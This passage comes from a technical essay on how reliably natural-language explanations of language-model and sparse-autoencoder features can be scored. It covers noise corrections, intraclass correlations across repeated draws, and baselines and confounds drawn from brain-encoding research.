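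Averaging several runs achieves much the same and also checks the assumptions. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of five runs has a reliability of 5 × 0.64/(1 + 4 × 0.64), or 0.90, so it should score 0.50 × √0.90 = 0.47. If it scores only 0.41, something is wrong with the assumptions.

The formula's most fragile assumption is that the errors in the two runs are independent. If both runs use the same random seed, or the second returns a stored answer, they agree perfectly and the formula makes no correction. The formula also assumes that the errors have the same variance in both runs and are unrelated to the activation. Even when these assumptions hold, the correction may be small, because Bills and colleagues average over the simulator's probabilities for each number, which already removes the randomness of sampling.

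Agreement between runs doesn't measure systematic misreading. Suppose the explanation is "the word 'stop' after a negation", but the simulator always ignores "after a negation" and marks every "stop". On the 10,000 passages from the previous section, its predictions score 0.49, although the explanation is perfect. Two runs correlate at 1, so the corrected score is also 0.49.

Misreading can also raise a score. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) points out that an explainer might use a concept it has misunderstood, or a code that people can't read. If the simulator shares the misunderstanding, the explanation still scores well, and correcting for random error raises the score further. The paper recommends using different models as explainer and simulator, and choosing a simulator that applies concepts the way people do. To check for hidden codes, Bills and colleagues tested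 whether people prefer high-scoring explanations, and Atkinson and Feucht report that they do.

For judging the explanation, 0.50 is the better score to report, but a single run of this simulator will score 0.40 when used to predict activations.

### Explanations that are too short or too vague

A feature may be active on several unrelated things. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) imagine one that responds to mentions of Socrates and to mentions of Los Angeles. For a rare feature that is either on or off, the correlation on ordinary text is close to √(precision × recall). If the feature has K equally common triggers and the explanation names one of them correctly, precision is 1 and recall is 1/K, so the score is about 1/√K. That is 0.71 for two triggers and only 0.45 for five, even though the explanation is accurate. A longer explanation that names all five triggers could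 score 1.

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) builds such explanations in several parts. One language model drafts a broad description, another breaks it into single conditions, and a clustering step groups the conditions into separate meanings. The method found about five meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, and between two and three in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. The last step revises each meaning's explanation several times, using its score as feedback. The final correlations ranged from 0.39 to 0.66, depending on the model and layer.

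These numbers don't yet show that an explanation with several parts is better than one with a single part. Liu and colleagues score each part only on the passages that belong to its meaning, which in effect tells the scorer which part applies. The gains of 0.05 to 0.10 in their main comparison come from revision, since the unrevised version has just as many parts. Measuring what a single sentence loses would require combining all the parts into one explanation and scoring it on the same passages as the single sentence.

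Vagueness is a separate problem from length. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, which found many false predictions among the best-scoring explanations, also questions whether ordinary language is the right medium, since a programming language might serve better if explainers had to learn a stricter kind of English.

Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, tried something in between. Their notation has symbols for an exact string, all forms of a word, and any word in a category such as colours. It can also restrict a pattern to a context or join patterns into a sequence. The description of the "stop" feature would be the category "negation" followed by the exact string "stop". On features from GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, these descriptions scored about as well as ordinary sentences. Their median length was 41 characters, compared with 139 and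 55 for sentences produced by two standard methods.

If vague wording were the main reason for low scores, a precise notation should have raised them, so the result counts somewhat against that explanation. But GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote and read all the descriptions, and it knew the notation only from a short definition and a few examples. Its unfamiliarity with the notation may have offset the benefit of greater precision. The notation also can't express degrees. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* adds them by describing a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, which brings explanations closer to encoding models.

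Nobody can search through all texts, so these comparisons cover only the best ones found so far and can't show the highest score that a text of a given form could reach. Without a limit on length, there is no bound below 1, since a reader could in principle compute every activation from a complete printout of the model's weights and code. It is more useful to measure how the score changes with length. If it levels off at 30 words, longer explanations aren't helping, though the reason could be that the simulator can't use the extra text well.

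### Features without a simple rule

OpenAI gives two reasons why a neuron might be hard to describe briefly. It may represent many concepts at once, or a single concept that people don't understand or have no word for. Researchers can measure how predictable a feature is without describing it by training a model to predict its activations from text. They fit the model on passages paired with the feature's activations, then test it on new passages. This is an encoding model with an AI feature in place of the voxel.

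The simplest version is a lookup table, which Bills and colleagues used as a baseline. It stores a neuron's average activation for each token and predicts that average wherever the token occurs. The 10,000 passages from the previous section show what such a table can miss. The feature is active in 60 passages with "don't stop" and 40 with "can't stop", and inactive in 300 with other uses of "stop":

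| Predictor | r on all 10,000 passages |
|---|---|
| Average activation for each word | 0.49 |
| Explanation: "stop" after "don't" | 0.77 |
| Average activation for each pair of words | 1 |

The table of single words predicts 0.25 for every "stop", so it has the same correlation as the explanation "stop", 0.49. One more word of context makes the feature trivial to predict, so it would be a mistake to treat 0.49 as the limit and conclude that the feature is hard to predict. The explanation in the middle row scores above 0.49 even though it misses 40 cases.

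A high score from a trained predictor is therefore more informative than a low one. If an explanation scores 0.4 and a trained predictor scores 0.9 on the same new passages, the text contains the information, and either the explanation leaves it out or the simulator fails to use it. If both score 0.4, the feature may be complicated, or the predictor may be too simple or have too few examples, especially if the feature is rare. The AI model itself predicts the feature with a score of exactly 1, so a claim that "no simple rule" predicts it can cover only the kinds of rule someone has tried.

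The predictor may also learn quirks of the training passages. Chen trained a small scorer on Neuronpedia's cropped excerpts, where the peak activation is nearly always in the middle, and its score fell by 63% on natural text. The comparison is fair only if the test passages are natural text.

Paulo and Belrose's intruder test also avoids explanations. A reader sees several passages that activate the feature and one that doesn't, and has to find the odd one out. If the reader succeeds, the active passages have something recognisable in common, even if nobody has described it. The result still depends on who is reading and which passages they see.

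Some features that look inexplicable can be explained with more attempts. Most pipelines write the explanation in one attempt from a fixed set of passages. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* lets a language model form a hypothesis, write new test sentences, look at the activations and revise. On hard-to-interpret SAE features, this method predicted activations 7.7% more accurately than existing methods. One feature that had puzzled the researchers responded to conceptual parallelism. *SAGE* (2025) similarly tests several competing explanations of each feature. For the features that improved, any limit estimated from single attempts would have been too low.

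### Experts who scored below the standard pipeline

In 2026, Parkhamchuk and Payne reported an experiment that seemed to show a ceiling directly. Their agent investigates features much as *Multi-shot AutoInterp* does, but it can also steer the model by raising a feature's activation while the model writes, then observe what changes. The agent still did not score higher than Delphi, EleutherAI's standard pipeline, which writes each explanation in one attempt. They then asked interpretability researchers to explain the same features by hand, using the tools on Neuronpedia, to find out whether the agent was weak or the scores had reached a limit.

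They compared all three on 27 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B. The human experts averaged 58% on detection, the agent 81% and Delphi 85%, compared with 50% for guessing. The experts had the best explanation for only one feature. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, wrote the automated explanations and scored all of them.

Parkhamchuk and Payne then sorted the features by how much of their total activation falls on the single most common token. The percentages below are averages of detection, fuzzing and a third score, which uses text embeddings to match explanations with passages:

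| Activation on the commonest token | Features | Best explanation | Experts | Agent | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | 91.6 | 70.0 | 91.6 | 89.5 |
| 20–50% | 12 | 89.3 | 70.2 | 83.1 | 87.2 |
| 10–20% | 5 | 79.0 | 67.0 | 75.6 | 77.6 |
| Under 10% | 5 | 76.7 | 59.5 | 74.2 | 76.2 |

The best scores fall from 92% to 77% as the features become more diffuse. Parkhamchuk and Payne take this as weak evidence that the quality of the SAE features limits the scores, because many features mix concepts or cover only an odd fragment of one. But they also report that the scorer penalises careful explanations. After looking at weak activations, which make up more than 98% of the total and are much noisier than the strong ones, the experts had added qualifications to cover them. If the scorer can't handle these qualifications, low scores may be poor evidence about the features.

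This second reading is a much more convincing explanation of the experts' low scores. The agent reached 92% on the five most concentrated features, so those features are easy to explain. The experts still averaged only 70% on them, and poor features can't be the reason.

In one case, Haiku almost certainly misapplied the expert's explanation. Delphi explained a feature as "The phrase 'so far'" and scored 97.5% on detection, so almost all the active passages must have contained "so far", and almost none of the inactive ones. The expert's explanation covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. Applied literally, it fits every passage that Delphi's does, plus any that contain the other two phrases. Its score should therefore have stayed close to 97% unless many of the inactive passages contained those phrases.

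The expert described another feature as responding to grammatical words used in nonstandard ways. This explanation had held up in manual testing, but it scored 30.5%, while an empty explanation would score about 50%. Reversing all of Haiku's verdicts would raise the score to 69.5%, so the explanation apparently carried information that Haiku used backwards.

A third low score has a different cause. The expert wrote that the feature anticipates a next word related to applications. This explanation scored 55%, compared with 85.5% for Delphi's description of the input. The expert described the feature's effect on the output, which detection doesn't test. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the features they examined are of this type.

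The embedding scores are consistent with this. They were 85.9% for the experts and 87.5% for both automated methods, so the experts had apparently identified the right subject matter. But embeddings are insensitive to fine qualifications, so these scores can't show that the qualifications were right.

OpenAI reported the opposite in 2023, when even GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than humans did. Explainers have improved since then, but the experts in the newer study also had a different goal. They had to meet five criteria, such as covering edge cases and describing effects on the output, and a high detection score was not one of them. A human score is a useful reference point only if the humans were trying to do what the score measures.

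The decline from 92% to 77% is harder to interpret. If it came only from a scorer that mishandles qualifications, the experts should fall further behind Delphi as features become more diffuse. There is no sign of this, since they trail Delphi by 19.5 points on the most concentrated features and 16.7 on the most diffuse. Delphi's explanations also score 13 points lower on the most diffuse features than on the most concentrated. Diffuse features seem harder to score well on, but with five features in each group, one or two odd cases could account for much of the difference.

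A feature that is harder to score well on isn't necessarily badly formed. A feature for month names would count as diffuse if all twelve months were equally common, since each would have about 8% of the activation. It would still be a good feature, and one explanation in the study, "month names in temporal contexts", scored 95% and 99% on the two main tests. Another, "function words in narrative text", sounds about as broad but scored 39% and 68%. The second feature might lack a clear rule, or it might have one that Haiku couldn't apply, because nearly every English sentence contains function words.

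The scores had also not reached a ceiling. Parkhamchuk and Payne mention that a simple script beat both Delphi and the agent by trying several ways of explaining each feature and keeping the highest-scoring result. Part of that gain may come from selecting scores that were high by chance. The agent had learned to write like Delphi because that style scored well. In one run it made 45 attempts to rephrase an explanation, gaining 2%, without investigating the feature any further. When two methods optimise for the same scorer, their agreement is poor evidence that the features allow no higher score.

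A follow-up could separate the two readings with the same 27 features. People, or a much stronger model than Haiku 4.5, would apply the experts' explanations to the original passages. If the scores rose to Delphi's level or above, the scorer was the problem. For the diffuse features, a predictor trained on text would be a more useful test. If it reached 95% where the best explanation reached 77%, the features would be predictable, and the 18-point gap would come from the explanations or from Haiku.

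## Repeating the measurement to see whether the score is stable

A feature's activation on a passage is the same every time, but the score of its explanation depends on choices that another researcher might make differently. If an explanation scores 0.6 on one set of ten passages and 0.2 on another, neither score is a good measure of how well it describes the feature. Researchers can repeat the scoring to see how stable the score is, much as neuroscientists replay a story to a listener to see how much of the brain response repeats.

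They can change five parts of the procedure. They can draw new passages from the same text collection, switch to another collection, have a different model write the explanation, reword the explanation without changing its meaning, or give it to a different scorer. (Running one scorer twice on the same input only reveals its random error, for which the previous section gave a correction.)

### The intraclass correlation

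Suppose we score many features several times each. Each feature has a lasting score, which is its average over endlessly many repeats, and single scores scatter around it. Write B for the variance of the lasting scores between features, and W for the variance of single scores within a feature. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is

ICC = B / (B + W)

If the stable part of the scores has a standard deviation of 0.1 and a fresh draw of passages adds error with a standard deviation of 0.2, the intraclass correlation (ICC) is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.04) = 0.2. The expected correlation between scores from two separate draws is also 0.2.

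The formula has the same form as the noise ceiling for a single trial, S/(S + N), but B and W describe how scores vary over a set of features, whereas S and N describe how one voxel's response varies during a story. Unlike a noise ceiling, the ICC doesn't limit how well an explanation can score. If every explanation in a set had a lasting score of 0.95, the ICC would be 0, because there would be no lasting differences between features.

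The ICC limits how well anything else can predict the scores. For example, researchers might correlate each feature's score with how often it is active to find out whether rare features are harder to explain. With an ICC of 0.178, that correlation can't exceed √0.178, or about 0.42.

### Reliabilities of four scores

Van der Ben and colleagues measured ICCs for SAE features from two language models, the small Pythia-160M and the Swiss model Apertus-8B. Most experiments used about 250 features. Google's Gemini Flash did all the scoring and, unless stated otherwise, wrote the explanations. For each of five draws, they picked ten passages at random from the 100 on which a feature was most active and had a new explanation written. They also compared four text collections (two of general web text, Wikipedia and computer code), two explainers, and four wordings of each explanation.

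Each cell gives the ICC for Pythia first and Apertus second:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw of passages | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

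By their standard, values below 0.5 are poor and values of 0.75 or higher are good. Apart from fuzzing, the scores are mostly stable when the wording changes, but none are stable across a new draw.

The ten highest-scoring features also change from draw to draw. Two lists of ten features picked at random from 239 would share 0.4 features on average. On Pythia, the top-ten lists from two draws shared about 0.3 features for simulation, 0.7 for purity, 0.9 for detection and 2.3 for fuzzing. Someone who picked the ten "best explained" features from one draw would pick almost entirely different ones from the next. Ties add to the problem for detection, because ten active and ten inactive passages only allow scores in steps of 0.05.

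Comparing the explanations doesn't reveal this instability. Explanations from different draws were more alike than those from different explainers, but their scores agreed much less. In one case, three draws led to the same explanation, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", but the simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01.

The table doesn't include the scorer because van der Ben and colleagues kept it fixed. *C²R* (2026), a paper on training SAEs, scored explanations with both GPT-5-mini and the larger GPT-5. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.81 to 0.94, depending on the training method. Two models from the same company may make the same mistakes, so less similar scorers could agree less.

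### Is the draw more important than the SAE?

Researchers often use these scores to compare SAE designs. Van der Ben and colleagues report in their main text that the draw accounts for 59% of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia and the SAE's architecture for less than 7%, but their detailed table lists 50% and 2%. The table's percentages for the five sources of variance add up to about 100, so they seem to leave out the lasting differences between features.

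Part of the draw's share looks like an artefact. The passages are supposed to be a fresh random choice for each feature, so lucky and unlucky choices should nearly cancel out in the average over 239 features. From the spread of the scores, one would expect that average to move by about 0.02 between draws. The average simulation scores moved far more:

| Draw | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
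| Pythia | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| Apertus | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 |

The two models' averages rise and fall together across the draws, even though the models have different features. Independent random choices would not cause this, so something must have differed systematically between the draws. Perhaps the same random seed selected the same positions in every feature's ranked list of passages. Purity shows the same pattern. By contrast, in tests of *SAEExplainer* (2026), a method for training explainers, the three main average scores varied little across four random seeds, with standard deviations of one to two percentage points.

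The shift also explains the negative ICCs. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, call a negative value simply a bad estimate, and show that the version of the ICC used for the draws is misleading when all the scores in one repeat move together. Write C for the variance of these common shifts, E for the remaining error and k for the number of draws. The estimate then comes out near

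(B − C/k) / (B + C + E − C/k)

which falls below zero whenever B is smaller than C/k. For simulation on Pythia, the five averages give C = 0.057, so C/k is 0.011. The variance between features in a single draw, B + E, averages 0.072. Setting the formula equal to the reported −0.021 gives B = 0.009. If all features are scored on the same draws, the common shift doesn't affect their ranking, and the reliability of that ranking is B/(B + E) = 0.009/0.072, or about 0.12. The same calculation gives 0.12 for purity on Pythia, and 0.04 and 0.01 for the two scores on Apertus. These values are still poor, but the rankings are not worse than chance.

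SAE architectures can differ in average score even when architecture accounts for a small share of the variance. On Pythia, the average simulation score was 0.76 for a standard SAE and 0.60 for a newer design called Matryoshka. With at least 100 features for each, that gap is more than three times its standard error. This gap doesn't establish a general ranking, since Matryoshka did slightly better on detection, and on Apertus it did better on simulation too.

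Noise makes such gaps look smaller when researchers express them in standard deviations, as *Clarifying the reliability paradox* points out for comparisons between groups of people. The observed gap is the true one multiplied by the square root of the reliability. With a reliability of 0.178, a true gap of 0.5 standard deviations would appear as 0.21.

### How many draws are enough?

Averaging over several draws makes a score more reliable. Rearranging the Spearman–Brown formula gives the number of draws k needed to raise a single-draw reliability ρ to a target T:

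k = T(1 − ρ) / [ρ(1 − T)]

For a target reliability of 0.8, the number of draws needed is 4(1 − ρ)/ρ. Detection on Pythia has a reliability of 0.178, so it needs 4 × 0.822/0.178 = 18.5, which rounds up to 19 draws. Fuzzing has a reliability of 0.349 and needs 8. On Apertus, detection needs 53 draws and fuzzing needs 21.

These numbers are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for detection on Pythia runs from 0.126 to 0.232, which corresponds to 28 to 14 draws. On Apertus, it runs from 0.014 to 0.132, which corresponds to 282 to 27 draws.

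For simulation on Pythia, the reported reliability of −0.021 gives −194 draws, which is meaningless. An estimate just above zero is hardly more useful, since 0.01 gives 396 draws and 0.02 gives 196. If the data can't show that features differ, they can't be used to estimate how much averaging would reveal the differences. The corrected reliability of 0.12 would give about 29 draws, but only if every feature is scored on the same draws and the correction is roughly right.

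Repeating the scoring is easier than scanning a person again. The five draws on Pythia took about six hours and 5,970 calls to a language model. Each draw used roughly five calls per feature, one for the explanation and four for the scores. Nineteen draws with detection alone would take 38 calls per feature.

However, 19 draws of ten passages from a pool of 100 would use most passages about twice. The average would approach the score for those 100 passages, so a researcher might as well test on all of them. It would also be an average over 19 explanations, so it would measure how well the explainer describes the feature. Anyone who wants to publish one particular explanation should keep it fixed and draw only new test passages. The reliability for that design could be higher or lower than 0.178.

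### Small differences or large errors

A low ICC can mean that the errors are large or that the features hardly differ. ERP Info's *Why experimentalists should ignore reliability and focus on precision* illustrates this with two simulated experiments that measure reaction times equally precisely. In the first, a careful researcher tests everyone under the same conditions, so people's averages are close together. In the second, a sloppy researcher tests some people who are tired and some who are not, so the averages are further apart. The split-half correlation is 0.59 in the first experiment and 0.97 in the second. In *Reliability and statistical power*, Krajcsi (2026) recommends distinguishing absolute reliability, the size of the error, from the size of the error relative to the differences between people.

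The distinction changes how the results of van der Ben and colleagues look. Multiplying the variance of the scores by 1 − ICC gives the error variance, and its square root is the typical error of a single score. For detection on Pythia:

| What changed | ICC | Standard deviation of scores | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Draw of passages | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
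| Explainer | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Wording | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

A new draw and a new wording change a feature's detection score by about the same amount, 0.05, or one passage in twenty. The ICC is "good" for wording and "poor" for draws mainly because scores in the wording experiment were spread about twice as widely as in the draw experiment. On Apertus, the ICCs are even further apart, at 0.93 for wording and 0.07 for draws, but the errors are again nearly equal, at 0.04 and 0.05. The draw does matter more than the explainer, and these two can be compared more directly because the spread of scores was similar in both experiments.

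Fuzzing has a related problem, because its average score was between 0.51 and 0.57 in every experiment, where chance is 0.5. If nearly all explanations score close to chance, there are few stable differences between their scores for a repeat to reproduce. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that fuzzing is unreliable and shouldn't be used alone, but their results may reflect this version of the test more than fuzzing in general.

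For simulation, the error is large even without the common shift, at about 0.25 on a scale where most scores lie between 0 and 1. The printed prompt calls for one predicted activation per passage, not one per token, so each correlation may be computed from only ten or twenty predictions. With twenty pairs of unrelated numbers, chance alone produces correlations with a standard deviation of 0.23.

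### Differences between text collections

The choice of draw or wording is arbitrary, so any effect it has on the score is error. A different explainer, however, may write a better explanation, which should score higher. Changing the text collection can also reveal something real about the feature. For one Pythia feature, the explanations from web text and Wikipedia were about bacteria, infections and diseases, while the one from computer code was about computer viruses. An explanation that mentions only diseases might score well on Wikipedia and badly on code, and both scores would be correct.

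Van der Ben and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement must still be noise, because scores differ even between the two collections of general web text. That is plausible, but each collection supplied only one set of passages per feature, so every comparison between collections also includes the effect of drawing new passages. In the table above, changing the collection moves a detection score about twice as much as drawing new passages does. The extra movement could come from real differences between domains or from features with few active passages. Only 121 of the 190 features active in all four collections had ten active passages in each.

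Drawing several samples from each collection would separate these causes. If a feature scores 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8 on Wikipedia and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4 on code, the difference between domains is much larger than the scatter within them. A researcher should then report two scores, because their average would describe neither domain.

### A standard error for each feature

The ICC describes a whole set of features, so judging whether one score is trustworthy requires a standard error for that score. With repeated draws, this is the standard deviation of the feature's scores divided by the square root of the number of draws. The algebra feature had simulation scores of 0.25, 0.73, 0.50, −0.01 and −0.18. Their average is 0.26 and their standard deviation is 0.37, so the standard error is 0.37/√5, or 0.16. Much of this scatter comes from the common shift, since four of the five scores are within 0.1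 of the average for all features in that draw. The same feature scored 0.65 on detection all five times.

If there is only one set of test passages, the bootstrap can estimate the score's standard error. The researcher draws passages from the set at random, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original. The standard deviation of the scores across many such sets is the estimate. This works only if the original set is varied enough to represent the text it came from. If three false positives in the set represent hundreds in the text, as in the "stop" example, the bootstrap will at least give a large standard error, but if the set contains none, the estimate will leave out the uncertainty they cause.

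Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, resample the data in this way and also repeat the search for an explanation each time. They applied two methods to neurons in an image model, using 100 resampled sets of images per neuron. For each neuron, they report the smallest group of concepts that accounts for at least 95 of the 100 results, rather than a single concept. One method often returned the same concept across resamples, while the other returned a more varied list.

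They also derive that the error of common scores falls with the square root of the number of test examples, so halving it takes four times as many. For AUC, the bound on the error is also proportional to 1/√[q(1 − q)], where q is the share of examples that contain the concept. If the concept occurs in one example in 1,000, the bound is about 16 times as large as with an even split. A test on ordinary text therefore needs far more passages than a balanced one to reach the same precision, and a standard error shows when a researcher has used too few.

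## Baselines, confounds and shared variance

An explanation can score consistently across draws of passages even if its meaning contributes little to the score. If the explanation is "angry outbursts such as 'stop'" and the simulator just marks every "stop", the anger contributes nothing. To detect this, a researcher needs a baseline as well as a noise ceiling. The baseline is the score that a simpler method reaches without the idea under test. Chance is usually too low a baseline. An R² of 0.35 is well above 0, but only slightly above the 0.30 that a list of words might reach. In brain research, better baselines have overturned some well-known conclusions.

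### Predicting the brain without any words

In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues reported that GPT-2 XL accounted for all of the explainable variance in one set of brain recordings. Across 43 models, better next-word predictors also predicted brain responses better, and even untrained networks did surprisingly well. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed the three datasets behind these claims. In the first, ten people read short passages in a scanner, one sentence at a time. In the second, five people with electrodes on the brain read 52 separate sentences. In the third, five others listened to eight stories in a scanner.

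The 2021 study randomly assigned the data to training and test sets, so the second sentence of a passage could be in the test set while the first and third were in the training set. Brain activity at neighbouring moments is similar, partly for reasons unrelated to the text. A model can therefore do well by predicting, for each test sentence, roughly the activity that its neighbours evoked.

To measure how well this trick works, Hadidi and colleagues built a model that encodes only which sentences are neighbours. They gave each sentence its own stimulus property, which is 1 for that sentence and 0 for all others. They then blurred the values within each passage, so the second of four sentences might have the values 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. With shuffled splits, this model predicted brain responses about as well as GPT-2 XL or better in all three datasets. When they held out whole passages, sentences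 or stories, its score was necessarily zero, because a new passage shares no properties with the old ones. GPT-2 XL's score also fell but stayed above zero.

Shuffling also changed which models and layers looked best. In the passage data, the early and late layers of GPT-2 XL scored highest with shuffled splits, but the middle layers scored highest when whole passages were held out. The two sets of layer scores were negatively correlated, at between −0.60 and −0.86. The link between how well a model predicts the next word and how well it predicts brain activity also disappeared when Hadidi and colleagues left out models that represent a word the same way in every context.

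Reviewing the 2025 preprint in *Open reviews*, Nastase asks whether slow drift in the scanner signal had helped the wordless model. According to the published version, earlier processing had already filtered out slow drifts. In the passage data, however, the filter removed only changes slower than about 200 seconds. Faster fluctuations remained, and a four-sentence passage takes about half a minute. Neighbouring sentences also tend to share a topic, and Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that the wordless model probably picks up some of this similarity.

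### Position and word rate

Holding out whole passages doesn't help against confounds that recur in every passage. In the electrode data, for example, activity in many places rises from the first word of a sentence to the last. Hadidi and colleagues therefore tested a baseline that contains only the position of a sentence or word and, for the scanner data, the number of words. To measure how much of a language model's success such a baseline accounts for, they calculate

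Ω = 1 − (R²(both) − R²(baseline)) / R²(language model)

If the language model alone explains 0.10 of the variance, the baseline 0.08 and both together 0.11, then Ω is 1 − 0.03/0.10, or 70%. (The printed formula takes a minimum where it needs a maximum, and would give 100% whenever the language model adds anything.) For GPT-2 XL, they found:

| Data | Wordless model, shuffled splits | Position and word rate, whole passages held out |
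|---|---|---|
| Passages | over 80% | over 85% (with word vectors) |
| Sentences | over 50% | over 80% |
| Stories | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

For the passages, the baseline in the last column also includes word vectors that ignore context. The figures for stories are the least informative because Ω divides by the variance GPT-2 XL explained, which was almost zero there. For an untrained GPT-2 XL, position and word rate accounted for over 98% of the explained variance in every dataset. This undermines the suggestion from 2021 that the architecture alone makes a network "brain-like".

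A confound can be part of what a study is trying to measure. Activity that rises over a sentence may reflect the reader putting its meaning together, and position would then predict the response because it tracks something about language. The overlap shows only that these data aren't enough to separate an effect of language from an effect of position alone.

Nastase agrees that shuffled splits are a mistake but warns against extending the result to the whole field. The stimuli were short and unusual, many laboratories already held out continuous stretches of data, and studies with far more participants have found the link with next-word prediction. The published version reports that only one of the 28 studies it reviewed that used other brain data had shuffled its splits. GPT-2 XL may also have been at a disadvantage, since it has 1,600 numbers per layer and the datasets have between 243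 and 1,317 samples to fit them.

Language models are more likely to beat simple baselines when the recordings are longer. *LITcoder* (Binhuraib, Gao and Ivanova, 2025) found that language models predicted brain responses better than word rate or context-free word vectors did in all three of its datasets of people listening to long stories. Shuffling the brain images before splitting them into training and test sets also inflated the scores here, in both datasets tested this way. Holding out continuous blocks instead lowered the scores, and discarding the images at the edges of each block lowered them further.

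Untrained networks also do worse on some other measures. In *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain*, the correspondence between individual components of the language model BERT and the brain's language areas disappeared when BERT was untrained. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* reports that correlations with fMRI responses are specific to models trained on human language.

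### Stricter controls on three other datasets

*Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (Jia, 2026) compared eight small language models with controls designed to resemble them. The controls included random numbers that change as smoothly over time as real activations, activations shifted in time, and activations from text with the words in the wrong order. The brain data were electrode recordings from people watching films (Brain Treebank) or listening to a podcast, and magnetic recordings from people listening to stories.

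Jia tested 432 combinations of dataset, model, layer and language quantity. A combination passed if the model beat both a set of simple properties and the strongest available control. Of the 144 combinations for each dataset, 38 passed for the films, 29 for the podcast and none for the stories. All 67 that passed involved either changes in meaning or updates of context, two of the six language quantities. Averaged over participants, the models' correlations were lower than the strongest control's by 0.067, 0.044 and 0.063.

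These averages make language models look worse than they are, because choosing the strongest of many controls favours those whose scores are high by chance. Suppose that a model and eight controls are all useless, and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best control will then average about 0.07, and the model will seem to trail by that amount. However, when Jia also compared the models with five control families one at a time, the models did no better than four of them. The models' raw correlations averaged only 0.006, 0.003 and about zero, with intervals that all include zero. Because the models predicted so little, the study can hardly show whether language models have an advantage in recordings that they predict well.

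### Baselines for an explanation

For an AI feature, the simplest control is to give the simulator another feature's explanation and score it on the same passages. Chen's shuffled explanations were such a control, and they scored close to zero, so nearly all of the original score depended on having the right explanation. But a randomly chosen explanation is easy to beat. Almost any text that mentions "stop" will beat "names of months" on the "stop" feature. The explanation of a similar feature, such as one for "bus stop", is harder to beat. If it scores almost as well, the scores don't show which of the two features the original explanation describes.

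Another baseline is a table of each token's average activation, which contains no information about context or meaning. An explanation that scores no better than the table may be correct, but a list of words would have predicted the activations just as well. Researchers have to compute the averages on text outside the test passages, because otherwise a token that occurs only once in those passages will appear perfectly predictable.

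Other controls test the feature rather than its explanation. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) scored an SAE left at its random starting values, so its "features" were random directions in the activity of Gemma 2 9B. A language model explained these features, then used the explanations to predict their activations. The correlations between predicted and actual activations were markedly lower than for trained SAEs, but their average was clearly above zero.

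One likely reason is that even a random direction in a trained model responds to real properties of the text. Another is that the test reused the passages the explanations were written from, so an explainer could score well by listing the active words. A trained SAE has the same advantage, so its score should be compared with the score for random directions, not with zero.

### Language models that never learned anything

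In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead. They replaced the learned weights of Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) with random numbers, then trained SAEs on the resulting activity in the usual way. They used Llama 3.1 70B to explain 100 features from each SAE and score the explanations with fuzzing.

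In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. The randomised versions of the smallest models scored relatively low, which fits an earlier finding that such scores distinguish trained from random single-layer networks. In another control, the trained model received new random numbers for every occurrence of a token, and fuzzing scores fell to near chance.

That control suggests that the random networks preserve some trace of a word like "stop" as long as it enters the network as the same numbers each time. An SAE can then find a feature that is active on "stop". The explanation "the word 'stop'" is true of that feature, and its score is justified. The score is misleading only if someone takes it as evidence that the model has learned something.

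Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is token i's share of the feature's total activation in its strongest passages. With logarithms to base 2, H is 0 for a feature that is active on only one token and about 3.6 for one spread evenly over the names of the twelve months. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In randomised models it was generally lower and showed no such rise. A table of token averages would therefore probably expose many of the random networks' features as simple word detectors, which fuzzing didn't.

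*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, repeated the comparison between trained and random networks on Pythia-1B and found clearer differences. SAEs from the trained model did much better at picking out given concepts and at removing a misleading association from a classifier. Part of that advantage may come from the model rather than the SAEs, since a random network contains less usable information. The trained model's SAEs scored only slightly higher on automated interpretability and did worse on one other test. These results rebut the claim that SAEs find nothing that training put there, but they support the narrower claim that explanation scores hardly differ between trained and random networks.

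Even tests of concepts can be easy to pass. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs with one part frozen at random values scored within 3 to 8% of fully trained ones when a classifier could use five features per concept. Another version, whose directions could move only slightly from their random starting points, reconstructed the model's activity about as well as a trained SAE.

### Splitting the explained variance

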